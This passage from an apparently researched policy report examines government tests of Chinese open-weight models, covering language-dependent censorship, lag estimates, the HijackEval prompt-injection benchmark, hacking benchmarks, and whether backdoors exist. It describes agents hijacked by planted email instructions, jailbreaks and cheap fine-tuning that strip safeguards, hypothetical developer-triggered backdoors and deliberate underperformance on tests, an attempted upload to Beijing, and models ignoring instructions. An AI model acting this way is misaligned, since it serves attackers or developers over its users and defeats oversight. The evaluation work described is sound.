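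In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It measured censorship but did not report a hijacking test. CAISI asked the model questions in four languages and calculated what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and the model was hardly censored in Spanish or Arabic.

CAISI's censorship test is the closest these assessments come to the paired tests that researchers use to look for triggers. CAISI changed only the language, and the Moonshot model's behaviour shifted in a way that suits the Chinese government. Moonshot may not have trained this difference in deliberately, since a model also learns from Chinese text that censors have already filtered. The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no censorship results.

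### How CAISI calculates a lag in months

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind comes from a method used to mark school exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. It put V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance. V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

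The formula assumes that a model performs as well as it can. If a hostile developer trained a model to fail hacking tasks, its θ would be lower and the model would appear further behind than it is. An evaluator who presumes hostility should treat the estimated lag as a maximum.

### The agent-hijacking test

CAISI tested for hijacking again with GLM-5.2, using a private benchmark called HijackEval. The model works as an agent in a simulated office, with tools for handling made-up emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI inserts an attack into one of these. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the week's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward a password. The benchmark measures whether the agent partly or fully carries out the attacker's task.

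CAISI tested 31 publicly available attacks with four attacker tasks and three places to hide the attack text. For each model and each of the 12 combinations of task and hiding place, it chose the attack that worked best in a set of practice scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate in new ones. This imitates an attacker who can try out attacks on the model beforehand. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

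CAISI also uses an automated system that repeatedly writes new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. Because this part of the test covered only one attacker task and one hiding place, the results support little more than CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 was "probably more robust" than other open-weight models.

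HijackEval measures whether a model follows instructions from outside attackers. A model with a backdoor could ignore all of them and still act on its developer's trigger, which CAISI's attack texts are very unlikely to contain. A developer that wanted sole control of its backdoored model would have a reason to make it resist other attackers. HijackEval therefore provides no evidence that GLM-5.2, which did well, is loyal to the user, or that R1-0528, which did badly, is loyal to DeepSeek.

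The test is still useful to someone who presumes the developer is hostile. A developer that knows its model is easy to hijack doesn't need to plant anything in the weights, because it can email the user malicious instructions that the model will follow, as any other attacker could. It can also deny responsibility for such an attack more easily.

CAISI's safeguards tests cover misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with jailbreaks, but it never refused to build software exploits in ten longer tasks without openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The tests cover sabotage only as something a user might ask for help with.

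### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 was almost entirely about hacking. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so differences of two or three points between reports mean little. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

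The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

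These results help an evaluator choose a sandbox, because a model that can attack a company network may also be able to attack the evaluator's. Open-weight models are catching up with the best closed models at hacking. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report that the company claimed a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench and said it would strengthen the model's safeguards before releasing it publicly. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced in April. If the two scores are comparable, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview about four months later.

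CAISI published its assessment on September 17. Later that month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

Japan's AI Safety Institute released results from its own tests of GLM-5.3 on October 30. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

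A private test came closer to examining whether a model serves its developer over its users. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, the company whose configuration mistake had let OpenAI's models reach the internet. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. These results are a good reason to restrict the model, but they are weak evidence that anything was planted in it, because UK AISI found in July that American models had ignored instructions too.

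### What the official tests leave out

The reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not describe any search for backdoors, unprompted exfiltration, or sabotage by the model. The security tests in the 2025 DeepSeek report covered hijacking and jailbreaks, and the GLM-5.3 assessment was about hacking ability.

CAISI may have done more testing than it has published. The White House told it to work with national security agencies, which might classify what they find, and publishing a list of the triggers it had tried would help a hostile developer avoid them. But the public can't know whether CAISI ran unpublished searches for triggers, so a company choosing a model can't treat these reports as assurance that the model is safe.

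In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China concluded that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committees relied on company documents, briefings and other people's research. Their investigation focused on where the models came from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them, according to the select committee's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

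Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the evidence behind the fifth finding. Only part of it concerns hidden differences, namely research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. For the rest, which concerns misuse, the committees cite GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits and an estimate that about $4,400 was enough to cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

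The research on code supports the finding, within limits. The prompts in a standard coding benchmark don't mention that the customer is in Tibet, so the benchmark would miss the difference. But CrowdStrike and Hirundo found the gaps by sending ordinary prompts many times and changing one phrase. Any evaluator with the weights can do this, so the official assessments could cover this kind of behaviour without new technology. The committees also have a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence.

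They recommend that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. This could be useful because customers who don't know that a product contains a Chinese model have no reason to look up CAISI's assessment of that model. For example, Anysphere built its flagship coding model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

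### The September 2026 advisory

One of the committees' sources is a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on a huge scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say the companies used networks of resellers to get round regional restrictions and break the American companies' terms of use.

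The advisory offers businesses little help with testing a Chinese model before they use it. Its three immediate recommendations are for American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly change the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with each other.

Changing the answers to make distillation less rewarding could even complicate an evaluator's work. A Chinese developer that trained on the altered answers might pass their faults on to its own model. An evaluator who later found strange behaviour in that model would have to consider another innocent explanation, that an American company had caused the fault without the developer's knowledge.

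### The dispute over testing

The Just Security article that favours restrictions on Chinese models also calls for faster and more standardised testing. CAISI's record lends some support to both requests. Its assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.3 came out about five weeks after the developers announced the models. Its assessment of Kimi K3 took a week but covered less. Companies can build a model into their products before an assessment comes out, and removing it later may be slow. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

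The tests also change from one report to the next. CAISI has used several hacking benchmarks, and neither Kimi report includes a hijacking test. A fixed set of tests would make models easier to compare, but it would also give a hostile developer a target to train for. It would be better to standardise the types of test and keep the questions private, as CAISI does with HijackEval.

The Chinese response is that such reports serve to sideline competitors. American policy gives that complaint some basis. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees also want an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems.

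The complaint is less convincing when applied to CAISI's measurements. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and reported that the model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. It also published GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking tests.

Some of CAISI's choices favour American models. In the GLM-5.2 report, it turned off the American developers' outside filters when measuring capability and turned them on when measuring security, which raises the American scores in both. Both choices are reasonable, because testing without filters shows the most a model can do, and testing with them compares the versions that customers actually get, since a self-hosted GLM-5.2 comes without filters. But the security gap reflects the filters as well as the weights.

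Some reasons for caution come from dependence on Chinese models and would remain even if evaluators could detect every backdoor. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of these models gives Beijing leverage and spreads security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

### Whether anyone has found a planted backdoor

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a major developer, Chinese or otherwise, deliberately planted a backdoor in a model it released. The best-known suspicious cases all have other plausible explanations. The gaps in code security could be a side effect of political training, Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing looks more like a leftover from training, and the known backdoor in DeepSeek-R1 came from an outsider.

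Neither the distillation allegations nor the House report's annex on Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force is evidence that anyone has put a trigger in the weights. If the allegations are true, six companies broke their competitors' rules and tried to hide it, which is a reason to trust them less. The annex concerns a possible motive for planting a trigger.

The lack of a public case is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked for one. Independent researchers have checked a few models, using methods that a careful developer could evade, and governments' published assessments mostly measured other things.
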